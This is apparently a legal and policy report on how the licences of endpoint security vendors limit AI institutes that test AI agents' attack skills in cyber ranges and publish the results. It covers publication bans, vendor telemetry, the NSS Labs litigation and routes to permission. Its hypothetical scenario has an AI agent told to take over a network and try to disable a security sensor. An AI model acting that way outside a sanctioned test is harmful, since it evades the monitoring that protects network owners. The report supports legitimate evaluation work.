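CrowdStrike allows a contractor to use its product if the contractor works solely for the customer's internal use, has a duty of confidentiality and is not a competitor. It defines a competitor as any business with security products or services substantially similar to its own. CrowdStrike's services include penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a client's network. Companies that build cyber ranges often run these tests too. SpecterOps, for instance, advertises that the people who design its ranges also run penetration tests for real clients. Such a company could count as a competitor, and a competitor may not use, view or host the product.

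A separate contract covers CrowdStrike's sensor, the program that runs on each computer. CrowdStrike treats anyone who installs the sensor without another valid agreement as having accepted these terms, so a contractor that installs it in its own test range may become a party to the contract. The terms exclude competitors and anyone with "interests or intentions adverse to CrowdStrike", a description CrowdStrike might apply to a firm hired to get past its product. They cap CrowdStrike's liability at $100 but do not cap the installer's.

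SentinelOne, Splunk and Palo Alto Networks let contractors operate a product for the customer, who must make sure the contractors follow the terms. If the contractor instead buys the licence and sells testing to the institute, it is using the product for somebody else's benefit, which CrowdStrike excludes, and may be providing it as a managed service, which Palo Alto Networks forbids. It is usually safer for the institute to hold the licence and the contractor to run the product. The institute's hosting contract should then give it control of the range, because CrowdStrike's customers promise that they control every system on which they install the product, and that they own it or may use it.

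Free trials are even more restrictive. Under the *Terms of Use* for CrowdStrike's website, trials started there are covered by the company's main terms, which allow only the customer's own employees to use a trial product. A range run by a contractor therefore cannot use one. CrowdStrike may also end a trial at any time by email. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks limit trials to 30 days unless they agree otherwise, and SentinelOne may charge its list price for any use beyond that.

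SentinelOne also takes ownership of customers' feedback on trial products and requires customers to report any perceived defect as soon as practicable. Its definition of these products contains a drafting error, but the clause appears to cover ordinary trials as well as beta versions. An assessor that saw the product miss an attack might therefore have to report it to SentinelOne promptly, and SentinelOne would own the written report.

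### One run under two contracts

Suppose a government institute buys an ordinary subscription and accepts the standard terms. A security contractor hosts the range and installs the product, and an AI developer supplies an unreleased model. The institute tells the AI agent to take over the network. Hours later, the agent tries to interfere with the product's sensor and fails, and nobody publishes anything.

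| What happens | CrowdStrike | SentinelOne |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor hosts the range and installs the product | Breach of 3.3(i) if the contractor counts as a competitor | Allowed, if the contractor acts only for the institute |
| The institute uses the product to test another company's model | Probably outside the licence in 3.2, which covers internal use only | Arguable under 2.4.1 and 3(iii) |
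| The institute counts the alerts | Arguable under 3.3(ix) | Breach of 3(vi) unless SentinelOne is involved and the institute is considering a purchase |
| The agent writes and runs attack code | Probably no breach of 3.3(vii) | Arguable under 3(v) |
| The agent tries to interfere with the sensor and fails | Arguable under 3.3(vi) | Breach of 3(vi) |
| The developer uses the transcripts to improve its model | Outside internal use, which excludes product development | Arguable under 3(iii) |

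Whether the agent fails matters only under CrowdStrike's terms, which forbid circumvention but forbid attempts only when they aim at unauthorised access. SentinelOne bans attempts as well as successes. Palo Alto Networks' rule against interference does not mention software, so it would apply only if the sensor counts as part of a subscription.

In every row, the institute is the party in breach because it is the customer. CrowdStrike treats a contractor's breach as the customer's, and neither vendor lets a customer avoid the restrictions by using third parties. The contractor breaches the vendor's terms only if it has accepted them itself, for instance by installing CrowdStrike's sensor without another agreement in place. It may still owe the institute compensation under their own contract. The developer has no contract with the vendor to breach. In theory, the vendor could sue the developer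 for inducing the institute's breach, but it would have to show that the developer knew of the terms and encouraged the institute to break them. That is hard to prove if the developer only supplied a model.

The developer can still put the institute in breach of contract without anyone noticing. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the output of every command goes there during the run, including any message from the security product. A developer with a competing security business would then see CrowdStrike's alerts even if the institute never shared the transcripts.

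The vendor's quickest remedy is to switch the product off. CrowdStrike may suspend a customer that breaches its restrictions, but it must make reasonable efforts to give notice and time to fix the breach. SentinelOne may terminate immediately, without a refund, if it believes that unauthorised use is likely to harm it, its products or a third party. SentinelOne's analysts may see what looks like a real attack and have no way of knowing it is a test. If an assessor loses the product after run 20 of 40, it cannot complete the remaining runs.

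The vendor may also be able to claim damages. SentinelOne removes its cap on direct damages for breaches of its restrictions and makes the customer pay for third-party claims that arise from those breaches. CrowdStrike's main terms keep a cap, equal to the fees for the product over the subscription, unless the customer has also infringed its intellectual property. A vendor may well argue that use outside the licence is such an infringement.

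### Who owns the record of the attack

CrowdStrike's main terms require it to keep "Customer Data" from the customer's computers confidential, but they exclude two large categories from that promise. "Execution Profile/Metric Data" is machine-generated data such as metadata about commands, scripts, files, processes and network traffic. "Threat Actor Data" includes malicious code, commands and techniques potentially related to unauthorised third parties. CrowdStrike may use what it collects to study trends, develop its products and warn other customers, as long as it doesn't identify the customer to them.

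An assessor could reasonably argue that the threat actor category doesn't apply to its agent, because the assessor let the agent in and it is therefore not an unauthorised third party. The word "potentially" weakens this argument. Even if it succeeded, it would help the assessor little, because the execution category covers much of the same activity and doesn't require an unauthorised third party.

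Both categories leave out information that identifies the customer. This protects the institute's name but probably not the scenario, because the invented company's servers, staff accounts and network layout don't identify any real customer. The institute also can't require CrowdStrike to delete these records afterwards. CrowdStrike promises to delete Customer Data and to try to destroy confidential information on request, but the two categories count as neither.

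SentinelOne goes further and claims ownership of its "System Data", including the intellectual property in it. This data includes malicious code, detections and telemetry relating to its products or to the environment in which the customer uses them. If an unreleased model writes a new exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and the sensor collects it, the contract, read literally, makes that exploit SentinelOne's property. The contract binds only SentinelOne and its customer, so the developer keeps whatever rights it had. But if the institute has promised the developer control over everything the model produces, it can't keep both that promise and its agreement with SentinelOne.

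Palo Alto Networks may use what it calls "Systems Data" to improve its products, develop new ones and do threat research. Unlike CrowdStrike, it promises to treat all of this data confidentially. It also promises not to train generative AI on Systems Data that identifies the customer, which implies that it may train on the rest. A developer might reasonably object if commands from its unreleased model were used to train another company's model.

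Splunk's customers own the logs they put into the product. Those who use its hosted service give Splunk a licence to use the logs to provide that service and as the product-specific terms allow. Customers who run Splunk on their own machines don't grant that licence, because their logs don't go to the hosted service. An assessor worried about secrecy will therefore usually have less trouble with the SIEM than with the endpoint product. Copying the endpoint product's alerts into Splunk doesn't change what the endpoint vendor may do with its own copy.

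### What the record gives away

Assessors pay a lot for scenarios no model has seen. In 2025 the British government awarded a £999,600 contract for realistic enterprise networks on which to test AI agents, according to Contracts Finder (2025). The supplier, listed as SpecOpsInc of Seattle, had to provide a solver for every task to show that the task could be done. Under the notice, task details "should not be tested on any model with logging". The notice gives no reason, but the likely one is that logged tasks could end up in the training data of later models. Ghanem describes a similar problem with public hacking challenges, whose solutions are effectively leaked because players post them online.

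An endpoint product in the range creates another such log. After one successful run, the vendor may hold a record of which machines the agent visited and what it did there, which is close to the written solution. The vendor has no obvious reason to leak this, but security companies regularly publish analyses of unusual attacks, and an analyst who didn't know the network was artificial might write one about the range. A later model could then learn the route from the published analysis.

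Telemetry also gives the vendor information about the model. Ghanem says that AISI often has only a short time with a model before its release. UK AISI has said that it tests models with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off, in configurations that are not commercially available. The vendor could therefore see what a model can do without its safeguards before the public knows that the model exists. A vendor that also develops frontier models would be learning about a competitor's model.

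The prompts and the model's written reasoning stay in the program that controls the agent. An assessor should be able to keep them from the vendor by running that program on a machine the endpoint product does not monitor. But the vendor can learn from the commands alone how fast the model works, which weaknesses it finds and how it recovers from mistakes.

Early runs can also affect later ones, because resetting the range does not reset the vendor's cloud. SentinelOne's customers agree to accept the updates the platform needs to work properly, so they may not be able to keep one version for the whole test.

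Suppose the product raises an alert in 2 of the first 10 runs and in 6 of the last 10. The vendor may have built a detection from the early runs, or the difference may be luck. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in six. The assessor can't tell from the results which happened, and the vendor's standard terms don't require it to say.

The error is worse when the assessor compares models. If it runs an older model in the first week and a newer one in the second, the product may have already learned from the same range by the second week, which would make the newer model look noisier than it is. Alternating the two models spreads any change in the product across both. Alternating does not help with comparisons against results from six months earlier, which AISI and others often want in order to show how fast models are improving.

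Vendors have a good reason to want this data, because records of an attack on one customer help them protect the others. Detections built from AI attacks in a test range could also protect hospitals and small companies that will never run such a test. An assessor may well want the vendor to have the records, but preferably after the last run and once the developer has agreed to disclose what they reveal about its model.

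## What has happened to testers who published without consent

Vendors seldom sue testers for publishing results. In the few cases that reached a judge, no one ruled on whether an ordinary publication ban binds a tester who has accepted it, the question that matters most to an AI assessor. Without such a ruling, a vendor can still switch the product off or refuse to sell it, and a lawsuit can wear a tester down even when the vendor loses the first round. This section describes the law in general terms and is not legal advice.

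### New York's case against Network Associates

In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion reviewed six firewalls, including Gauntlet, made by Network Associates, which also sold McAfee antivirus software. The magazine had apparently asked for permission and been refused. Gauntlet did poorly in the review, and Network Associates protested, quoting its ban on publishing reviews or benchmark results without consent. No worse consequence for the magazine appears in the court record.

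New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated and then took the company to court. The company told him that it had never withheld consent or enforced the clause, which is hard to reconcile with the magazine's experience. In January 2003 a trial judge, Marilyn Shafer, permanently barred Network Associates from selling software with that wording. Her opinion, *People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*, on FindLaw, rests on the narrow ground that the wording could deceive customers, and she held that New York law did not require proof that it had deceived anyone. The company had printed the ban on its disks and download page, among "other rules and regulations", and told customers to read the licence in the box. That licence contained no such ban and claimed to be the entire agreement, so a customer who read both could reasonably conclude that the ban came from a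 law or some outside body.

Shafer therefore didn't decide whether a ban inside the licence is valid. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) describes the ruling as a warning to vendors that left many questions open. CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all put their bans in the contract itself, so her reasoning doesn't apply to them. It could still help an assessor if a ban appears only on a download page or in a manual, and the licence states that it is the whole agreement.

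Shafer also ordered the company to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before using any other wording to restrict the publication of tests. By then, Network Associates had written a milder text for new products, which asked testers to contact the company first and check that they had the right version. This text addresses the vendor's fair complaint about outdated tests and leaves testers free to publish. However, the attorney general also presented a licence printed in September 2001 that still restricted publication.

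### CrowdStrike's suit against NSS Labs

NSS Labs was a Texas company that ran private tests of security products for vendors and published comparisons of competing products. In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired it to test Falcon, its endpoint product, privately. CrowdStrike thought the results were wrong, and NSS tested again. While the two companies were discussing a third round, NSS announced that it would also test Falcon publicly, using a copy it got through the reseller Constellation.

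CrowdStrike sued on 10 February 2017, four days before the start of the RSA Conference, a large security event where NSS planned to present its report. It asked for an emergency order to stop NSS from publishing anything about CrowdStrike. The US District Court for the District of Delaware refused within days, in *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc*. It found against CrowdStrike on all four questions that American courts consider for such a request: whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether it will otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, which side an order would hurt more, and what the public interest favours.

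CrowdStrike's contract claim relied on the private testing agreement, which barred NSS from using CrowdStrike's confidential information for a public test. NSS replied that it had used nothing from the private work, and the judge saw no convincing evidence that it had. NSS may have wrongly kept the private copy of Falcon, but money could compensate CrowdStrike for that, and keeping it was unrelated to the harm from a bad review.

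CrowdStrike's second claim most closely involved the standard terms that an AI assessor would face. Constellation had accepted those terms, which barred outsiders from using the product and prohibited competitive analysis. CrowdStrike argued that NSS had knowingly led Constellation to break them. NSS answered that it never had to click through any terms, and the judge found no evidence that NSS knew of Constellation's contract. Even if the claim was sound, an order could not prevent a breach that had already happened.

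The trade secrets claim failed because NSS had run a "black box" test, in which the tester attacks the product and records the outcome without looking inside. The judge accepted that Falcon's detection methods are trade secrets, but read the report and found none of them in it. By the same reasoning, a count of alerts from an AI agent's runs should not reveal trade secrets, but a transcript that reproduces the text of the alerts might.

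The judge's reasoning on reputation is probably the most useful part of the ruling for other testers. He wrote that CrowdStrike could publicly rebut wrong results, so the damage was not irreparable. An order would have stopped NSS from publishing "likely true and legitimately obtained data" and put its business at risk, because any vendor that disliked a method could then block a report. He also thought the public would gain from seeing the two companies argue.

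This was a preliminary ruling on a thin record, and NSS had never accepted CrowdStrike's standard terms. An institute that has clicked "accept" is a party to the contract and knows about the ban. It also hasn't published yet, so a court could still stop it. The judge's points about reputation and the public interest would help such an institute, but his reasons for rejecting the contract and interference claims mostly wouldn't. A tester who copied NSS's approach today would also face CrowdStrike's separate sensor terms, which ban publishing performance data, though the tester could argue that it never had fair notice of them.

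### The retraction

NSS published the report at the conference and gave Falcon a "caution" rating. CrowdStrike continued its lawsuit. NSS's chief executive, Vikram Phatak, told CyberScoop that the suit limited what the company could say and in effect stopped it from debating the facts publicly. So the debate the judge had hoped for was at best one-sided.

In May 2019 CrowdStrike and NSS Labs settled on confidential terms. NSS withdrew the Falcon results and apologised, and the apology was part of the settlement, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing*. In the statement quoted in Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019), NSS admitted that its testing was incomplete and that it had not properly configured Falcon with prevention features enabled.

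Outsiders can't tell how much the retraction reflects the evidence and how much it reflects a wish to end the suit. No court found the results false. The judge had called them likely true without examining the configuration. The fault NSS admitted is specific and believable, and it would invalidate any test of how well a product blocks attacks. An assessor in a similar dispute would be much safer with a dated export of the product's settings, ideally one the vendor had checked before the first run.

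CrowdStrike needed two years of litigation to get what the judge had refused it within a few days. By then, the report had already had its effect at the conference.

### NSS Labs' antitrust suit

In September 2018, while the first case was still open, NSS sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body with vendors and testers as members. NSS accused the vendors of agreeing to boycott testers who did not follow AMTSO's testing standard, and of agreeing to license their products on terms that prevented comparative tests. The second accusation could have led to a ruling on whether publication and testing bans are lawful when a whole industry adopts them.

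American courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by their effect on competition, which is much harder to prove. A 2004 law spares standards bodies from the stricter rule if, among other things, their procedures balance the interests involved. AMTSO claimed this protection. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the US Department of Justice urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified because, as AMTSO admitted, its vendors outnumbered its testers. The department did not discuss the licence terms, so its statement gives testers no support on publication bans.

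In August 2019 Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the complaint but allowed NSS to amend it. According to the *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she thought there might be a factual dispute about AMTSO's protection but did not need to settle it. The standard was voluntary, AMTSO had given a plausible reason for it, and ESET had voted against it. NSS had not properly defined the markets or shown that the vendors had power in them.

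NSS's argument about the licence bans also failed. NSS suggested that the bans kept it from testing Symantec's and ESET's products, but the judge found no specific facts in the complaint to support this, and the complaint did not claim that ESET's licence contained one. She therefore never considered whether vendors would break the law by adopting bans together. NSS would have had to prove that the vendors had an agreement, and similar wording in several licences is weak evidence of that because each vendor has its own reasons to want the clause.

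NSS filed a new complaint in October 2019, and the defendants again asked the court to dismiss it. NSS withdrew the case on 3 December, a day before its answer was due, according to WSGR, the law firm that represented Symantec. NSS Labs (2019) said the withdrawal was without prejudice, meaning it could sue again. NSS closed in October 2020 and blamed the pandemic.

By then NSS had already stopped naming vendors with low scores, starting with its 2019 endpoint test. Its new chief executive, Jason Brvenik, called the policy "promote, not demote" in TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*, and presented it as a choice to focus on vendors that did well. NSS may also have had commercial reasons, since vendors were among its customers, but it made the change while both lawsuits were open. The change left buyers with much the same information as a publication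 ban would have.

### What a vendor can do without a court

Cisco stopped an NSS test without going to court. NSS wanted to include Cisco's Viptela software, which manages traffic between a company's offices, in a comparison, but the two disagreed about the method and Cisco withdrew. NSS then bought the software for between $30,000 and $40,000, and Cisco refused to supply the activation key. TechTarget's *NSS Labs-Cisco spat raises licensing restriction enforceability* quotes Jeremy Aber, a lawyer for software makers, who saw nothing unlawful in this as long as Cisco returned the money.

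The same tactic would work well against an AI assessor, because most endpoint products are useless without an account on the vendor's cloud. An assessor that announces a comparison before it has a signed agreement may no longer be able to buy one of the products. Hiding the purpose is a poor solution, because an assessor that lies to a salesperson about its plans gives the vendor a claim for misrepresentation as well as breach of contract. CrowdStrike publicly accused NSS of obtaining products "through fraudulent means".

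CrowdStrike can suspend a customer for breaching the restrictions, or when it believes there is a significant threat to the security or integrity of its products. An AI agent that tries to disable the sensor could trigger a suspension on the second ground, even if the assessor has permission to test and publish. The permission should therefore also limit the vendor's right to suspend during the test period.

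CrowdStrike's and SentinelOne's publication bans continue after the contract ends, and SentinelOne's has no end date. SentinelOne's confidentiality duty is separate and ends after three years, so a result may still fall under the ban after it stops being confidential.

The vendor may also ask a tester to destroy evidence. When a SentinelOne contract ends, the customer must destroy SentinelOne's confidential information if the company asks in writing. SentinelOne could argue that this includes the saved alerts behind a published figure, and an assessor can't defend the figure without them. CrowdStrike requires only reasonable efforts to destroy its information and lets customers keep what they need under the law or a retention policy. Public bodies that must archive their research should ask every vendor for terms at least as permissive as CrowdStrike's.

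Vendors can easily send letters of complaint. The University of Wisconsin stood by DeWitt and Miller when vendors complained, but an assessor that depends on the vendor for its next test, or for help after a real intrusion, may give in to a similar letter.

### What a vendor could win in court

The table shows the remedy clauses in the contracts of the two endpoint vendors whose bans an assessor is most likely to breach by publishing an alert count.

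| | CrowdStrike | SentinelOne |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages | Fees for the product over the subscription; no cap for infringing intellectual property (10.1) | No cap for breaking the restrictions or confidentiality (10.3) |
| Lost profits | Neither side can claim them, except for infringement (10.1) | Neither side can claim them (10.4) |
| Injunctions | Both sides agree that a breach of confidentiality causes irreparable injury (7.5) | Either side may seek one for a breach of confidentiality without showing irreparable harm (7.3) |
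| After the contract ends | Restrictions and confidentiality continue (13) | Restrictions continue (11.3); confidentiality lasts three more years, longer for trade secrets (7.1) |
| Law and courts | California law and Santa Clara County courts, unless regional terms differ (14.3) | California law and Santa Clara County courts, usually after mediation there (12.4) |

SentinelOne's contract allows unlimited liability when a customer breaks the use restrictions, but it still rules out claims for lost sales and goodwill, which make up most of the harm from a headline like "12 alerts in 40 runs". SentinelOne would have to identify some other loss that the headline directly caused. Palo Alto Networks and Splunk also lift their liability caps for such breaches, so their customers should check whether the contract separately excludes lost profits.

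CrowdStrike can avoid both its cap and its exclusion of lost profits if it shows that the customer infringed its intellectual property. It would have trouble showing this for publication alone. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's rights under copyright law, such as the right to copy. Publishing an alert count does not copy the software, but running the software for a purpose outside the licence is riskier, since American courts often treat loading a program into memory as copying it.

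A vendor would probably care more about stopping the report than about damages. Clauses on irreparable harm make that easier, but CrowdStrike's and SentinelOne's cover only breaches of confidentiality, and their publication bans are elsewhere in the contract. To use the clause, either company would have to argue that the alert count is confidential information. This would be easier for SentinelOne, because its customer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that an exception applies, for instance that it developed the information independently. Splunk's clause also covers breaches of the use restrictions. American judges usually treat such clauses as evidence and decide for themselves whether the harm is irreparable, so the Delaware judge's point that a vendor can answer a report publicly would still matter.

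Where a dispute is heard may matter more than which law applies. A British or German university sued under these contracts would need lawyers in California. SentinelOne's contract also makes the losing side pay the winner's reasonable legal fees, which could easily exceed any damages. An exhibit to CrowdStrike's contract sets different terms for some regions. A European customer should check it, and any other vendor's regional terms, for a clause that sends disputes to arbitration in London. Arbitration there would be closer to home, but it is normally private and sets no public precedent. Arbitration awards are also often easier to collect abroad than court judgments, because most countries enforce them under a 1958 convention.

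CrowdStrike accepts that its disputes with the US government fall under federal procurement law and the Contract Disputes Act, and that the California clause does not apply. Under that act, a company must first take its claim to the agency's own contracting officer, a process poorly suited to stopping a report that is about to be published.

### Laws that could override a ban

Wheeler's model for outlawing these clauses is the US *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016*. It appeals to testers because the reviews it protects include a "performance assessment", a term that fits an alert count fairly well. The judge in Delaware cited the Act as a sign that the public has an interest in product tests, but he didn't use it to strike out CrowdStrike's terms.

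The Consumer Review Fairness Act is hard for an institution to use because of its definitions. It protects reviews by "an individual who is party to a form contract", and defines a form contract as one with standardised terms imposed on an individual without a meaningful chance to negotiate. A government institute or company isn't an individual in the ordinary sense, and an institute that negotiates its terms probably loses the protection on that ground as well. ZwillGen's *The Consumer Review Fairness Act May Require Changes to Your Online Terms* accordingly directs its warning at companies that sell to consumers. The act also lets vendors protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information. It would most plausibly protect a researcher who accepted a consumer product's licence in their own name and tested the product on their own computer, but few endpoint products are sold that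 way. A similar California law on customers' statements also covers only consumer contracts.

Another attempt was a section added in 2002 to the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a model law on software contracts. It makes a term unenforceable if the term stops an end user from lawfully discussing generally available software in public. Only Maryland and Virginia had adopted the model law by 2003, according to FindLaw's commentary, and critics doubted that the section would cover professional reviewers. CrowdStrike's contract excludes the whole model law.

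A more recent American ruling may help testers more than either of these. In *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed the social network X's suit against a non-profit that had published critical reports about it. X accused the group of collecting posts in breach of X's terms and sought the advertising revenue that X lost after the reports. The judge held that X could not use a contract claim to recover for damage to its reputation without the proof that a defamation claim requires. He also applied California's law against suits that target speech on public issues, which lets a defendant end such a case early and recover its legal fees.

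A security vendor would point out that X's terms restricted data collection, whereas its own customers promised not to publish. It could cite *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), in which the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not excuse a newspaper from a promise to keep a source's name secret. This argument is reasonable, and the non-profit's victory over X does not settle it. X also appealed, so anyone who wants to rely on that victory should check what happened afterwards.

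Under the EU's Software Directive of 2009, anyone entitled to use a copy of a program may observe, study or test how it works, without the owner's permission, to determine the ideas and principles behind it. They may do this only while loading, running or otherwise using the program in ways they are entitled to. Contract terms that take this right away are void. The UK kept the same right after Brexit, in sections 50BA and 296A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988.

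SAS Institute's dispute with World Programming shows how much the country can matter. World Programming, a British company, studied a licensed copy of SAS's statistics software to write a competing program. SAS claimed that this went beyond the licence. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that a licensee may study a program in this way, and the English courts then rejected the licence claim. American courts reached the opposite result on the licence and ordered World Programming to pay about $79 million, including tripled damages. An English judge refused to enforce that judgment in 2018. World Programming was a commercial rival, and the American jury also found that it had deceived SAS to get the licence, so an independent assessor is unlikely to be treated as harshly.

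The right to study would help an assessor much less than it helped World Programming. It applies to a copy of a program, and the customer of a cloud-based endpoint product has a copy of the sensor but not of the system that analyses the data. The right is a better fit for a SIEM that runs entirely on the assessor's own machines, but counting alerts measures how well the product performs, which is arguably a different purpose from working out the ideas behind it. The larger difficulty is that neither the directive nor the British act mentions publication. An assessor could use them to defend the test against a clause that forbids efficacy testing, but a court could uphold that defence and still enforce a separate ban on publishing the result.

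Newer European legislation does not obviously close the gap. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers to deal with reports of security flaws in their products but gives customers no right to publish performance figures. Ordinary contract law may do more in some countries. German courts, for example, can strike out unfair standard terms in contracts between businesses, though a vendor whose contract specifies California law would argue that German rules don't apply.

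### How the risk falls on different testers

Lawyers disagree about whether these bans are enforceable. Aber told TechTarget that there was "no case law that says it is not enforceable" and that he would still write a ban into a client's contract. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, thought that Cisco would probably fail to enforce its ban, partly because of the 2016 act. No well-known case has upheld a ban against an independent tester who accepted it, so the lack of case law that Aber described applies to both sides. Walsh's argument from the act is weak for a corporate customer, though her broader point about the public interest fits the Delaware ruling. A lawyer advising on a particular test should look for decisions since 2024, because one appeal court ruling could change the answer.

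A public institute has the strongest legal position. Courts in England can't grant an injunction against the Crown in an ordinary contract claim, so a vendor could not get one there to stop a report by an institute that is part of a government department. The vendor could still ask for damages or a declaration that the institute had broken the contract. British buyers should also check which terms apply. CrowdStrike filed its standard terms for the government's Digital Marketplace, a catalogue of cloud services, in April 2024, but the government's own contract may take priority where the two conflict. The institute's main risk is practical, because it needs vendors to keep selling to it and would have trouble explaining why it knowingly broke a contract, even if it won in court.

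Universities have lawyers and a tradition of defending publication, and Wisconsin's refusal to withdraw Miller's paper is encouraging. An American state university may also be immune from suits in federal court or another state's courts, unless the state has given up that immunity. But the person most at risk may be a doctoral student who accepted the licence from a laboratory computer. Before the test, the university should decide who the customer is and confirm in writing that it will defend the staff and students involved. Otherwise the student may have to deal with the vendor's letter alone, and withdrawing the paper will seem sensible.

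A small contractor should not publish against a ban in the hope that a court will refuse to enforce it. NSS Labs was an established company with a federal ruling in its favour, and it still retracted its results. A contractor with ten employees could have a winning case but be unable to pay for it, particularly if it has to mediate in California first. It may also have promised its client that it holds all the permissions the project needs, in which case publishing could breach two contracts. If the client wants to publish without the vendor's consent, the client should hold the licence, issue the report under its own name and agree in writing to cover the contractor's legal costs.

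## Ways to get permission to test and publish

Few assessors can risk publishing first and disputing the licence afterwards, so most will have to ask the vendor. The vendor can give permission in several kinds of contract, and an assessor can sometimes avoid needing it by choosing a different product. The times in this table are rough estimates, except for the limit on trials.

| Route | Who grants it | What it permits | Time to arrange | Where it fails |
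|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase with written consent | Someone authorised to sign for the vendor | Whatever the consent names | Weeks to a few months | A salesperson or reseller gives the consent, or it omits a clause |
| Vendor trial | The vendor's sales team | Private evaluation by a possible buyer | Days, but the trial often ends after 30 days | The publication ban still applies |
| Laboratory or not-for-resale licence | The vendor or a reseller | Use on non-production machines | Days to weeks | The publication ban still applies |
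| Research licence | The vendor's lawyers and product team | Testing, and publication on agreed conditions | Months | The vendor refuses or insists on a veto |
| Cooperation agreement | The vendor and the assessor jointly | Testing with the vendor's help, and publication if the contract provides for it | Months, sometimes longer | The vendor gains influence over the test |
| Commercial test laboratory | The laboratory, under its own arrangements with vendors | A test by the laboratory's method | Months | Those arrangements may not cover an AI attacker or the client's own report |
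| Product without a publication ban | Nobody needs to | Testing and publication within the licence | None | The product may not be the one that matters |

### Consent in an ordinary purchase

An ordinary purchase can include permission to publish, but only if the vendor gives it in the form its contract requires. Under the terms CrowdStrike filed for British public buyers, an order overrides the standard terms only if an authorised CrowdStrike signatory signs it and it expressly names the clauses it replaces. The change then covers only the products on that order. A line that simply allows the customer to publish its research would not be enough, because it doesn't name the clause it replaces.

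For an AI test, the order would have to identify several clauses besides the publication ban in 3.3(ix): 3.2 if the institute's test falls outside internal use, 3.3(vi) if its agent attacks the sensor, and 3.3(ii) and section 7 if its report reproduces alerts. If the contractor running the range also sells penetration tests, the order should also lift the ban on competitors in 3.3(i).

Palo Alto Networks rejects any purchase order term that conflicts with its licence. It accepts waivers and amendments only in writing, signed by both sides, so an assessor needs a separate document. Neither side may use the other's name publicly without written permission. To say whose product it tested, an assessor therefore needs permission to use the company's name as well as a waiver of the benchmark clause.

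In its US federal terms, CrowdStrike also accepts no obligation under a reseller's agreement unless one of its own officers has signed it.

The assessor should ask for permission to publish before it has any results. A vendor that sees the alert count first can refuse if the count is bad, and readers would then see only the products that did well.

### Trials and laboratory licences

A trial is the quickest way to get a product into a test range, but the publication ban still applies. SentinelOne's *Master Subscription Agreement* requires the customer to uninstall the product when the 30-day trial ends and confirm this in writing. Both sides must also discuss the results "in good faith". The customer can use that discussion to ask for permission to publish, but SentinelOne has no duty to give it and will by then know how its product performed.

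Thirty days is also short for an AI test. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 15.4 hours, so 40 consecutive runs would take almost 26 days, leaving hardly any time to install the product or repeat a failed run. Running several copies of the range at once would save time if the trial includes enough devices. CrowdStrike agrees the trial length with each customer, which suits a long test better if no contractor is involved.

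The laboratory licences that Palo Alto Networks and other vendors sell, sometimes labelled "not for resale", don't give the buyer any right to publish either.

In its US federal terms, Splunk forbids customers to use its test and development licences for any "productive business or purpose". That limit could apply to an institute whose business is testing, so the institute should ask Splunk to confirm, in the order, that its licence allows a published evaluation.

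### Research licences and cooperation agreements

The endpoint vendors' standard terms don't include a research licence, so the assessor and the vendor have to write one. This licence suits an assessor that wants to run the test alone. The vendor permits the tests and the publication and sets conditions, but takes no other part. The vendor's sales staff rarely have the authority to agree to this, so the request needs to reach its lawyers and whoever is responsible for the product.

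Under a cooperation agreement, the vendor also contributes work, such as configuring the product or explaining its alerts. The best-developed public example is the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a laboratory of NIST, the US standards agency. It announces a project in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, and invites companies to offer suitable products. Companies that join sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that a 1986 US law allows federal laboratories to make with outside partners. They supply products and staff time. The laboratory assembles the products into working systems, called builds, and publishes instructions for reproducing them.

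The centre's guide to zero trust, an approach to security in which a network trusts no device by default, shows what this can achieve. It describes 19 builds that used products from 24 companies, including Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. NIST called for partners in October 2020 and published the final version in June 2025. An AI assessor with a few weeks' access to an unreleased model can't wait that long. But much of the time went into building 19 systems, and a single range with one endpoint product should take far less.

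These guides are only a partial precedent, because they show how products work together and do not count the attacks each one misses. A vendor gives up little by appearing in a guide that helps customers install its software, but may be less willing to approve a report that an AI agent got past that software in 28 of 40 runs.

The law behind these agreements lets a federal laboratory withhold commercially sensitive results for up to five years, even from freedom-of-information requests. A vendor could ask for that protection to cover alert counts, so a cooperation agreement could be as restrictive as the standard terms. The laboratory also can't pay its partner under a cooperation agreement. CAISI is part of NIST and could use the same type of agreement, but it should list in the agreement the figures it intends to publish.

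MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, offers a closer precedent for detection results. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, vendors sign up and pay to have their products tested against an imitation of a known attacker, and MITRE publishes what each product detected without ranking them. Vendors have accepted this for years, which shows that many will consent to named results if they know the rules beforehand. Participation is voluntary, though, and Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all declined to take part in the 2025 round.

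### Commercial test laboratories

Some companies test security products commercially and regularly publish results that name the products. Most depend on the vendors' cooperation. SE Labs, a British company, tested Palo Alto Networks' endpoint product Cortex XDR in April and May 2025 (*Advanced Security Test Report*, 2025). The testers followed vendors' recommended settings where vendors supplied them. In one part of the test, they turned off the product's protection and recorded what it detected as the attackers moved through a network. In the other, they left protection on and sent it ransomware. The product scored 100% overall and won an award.

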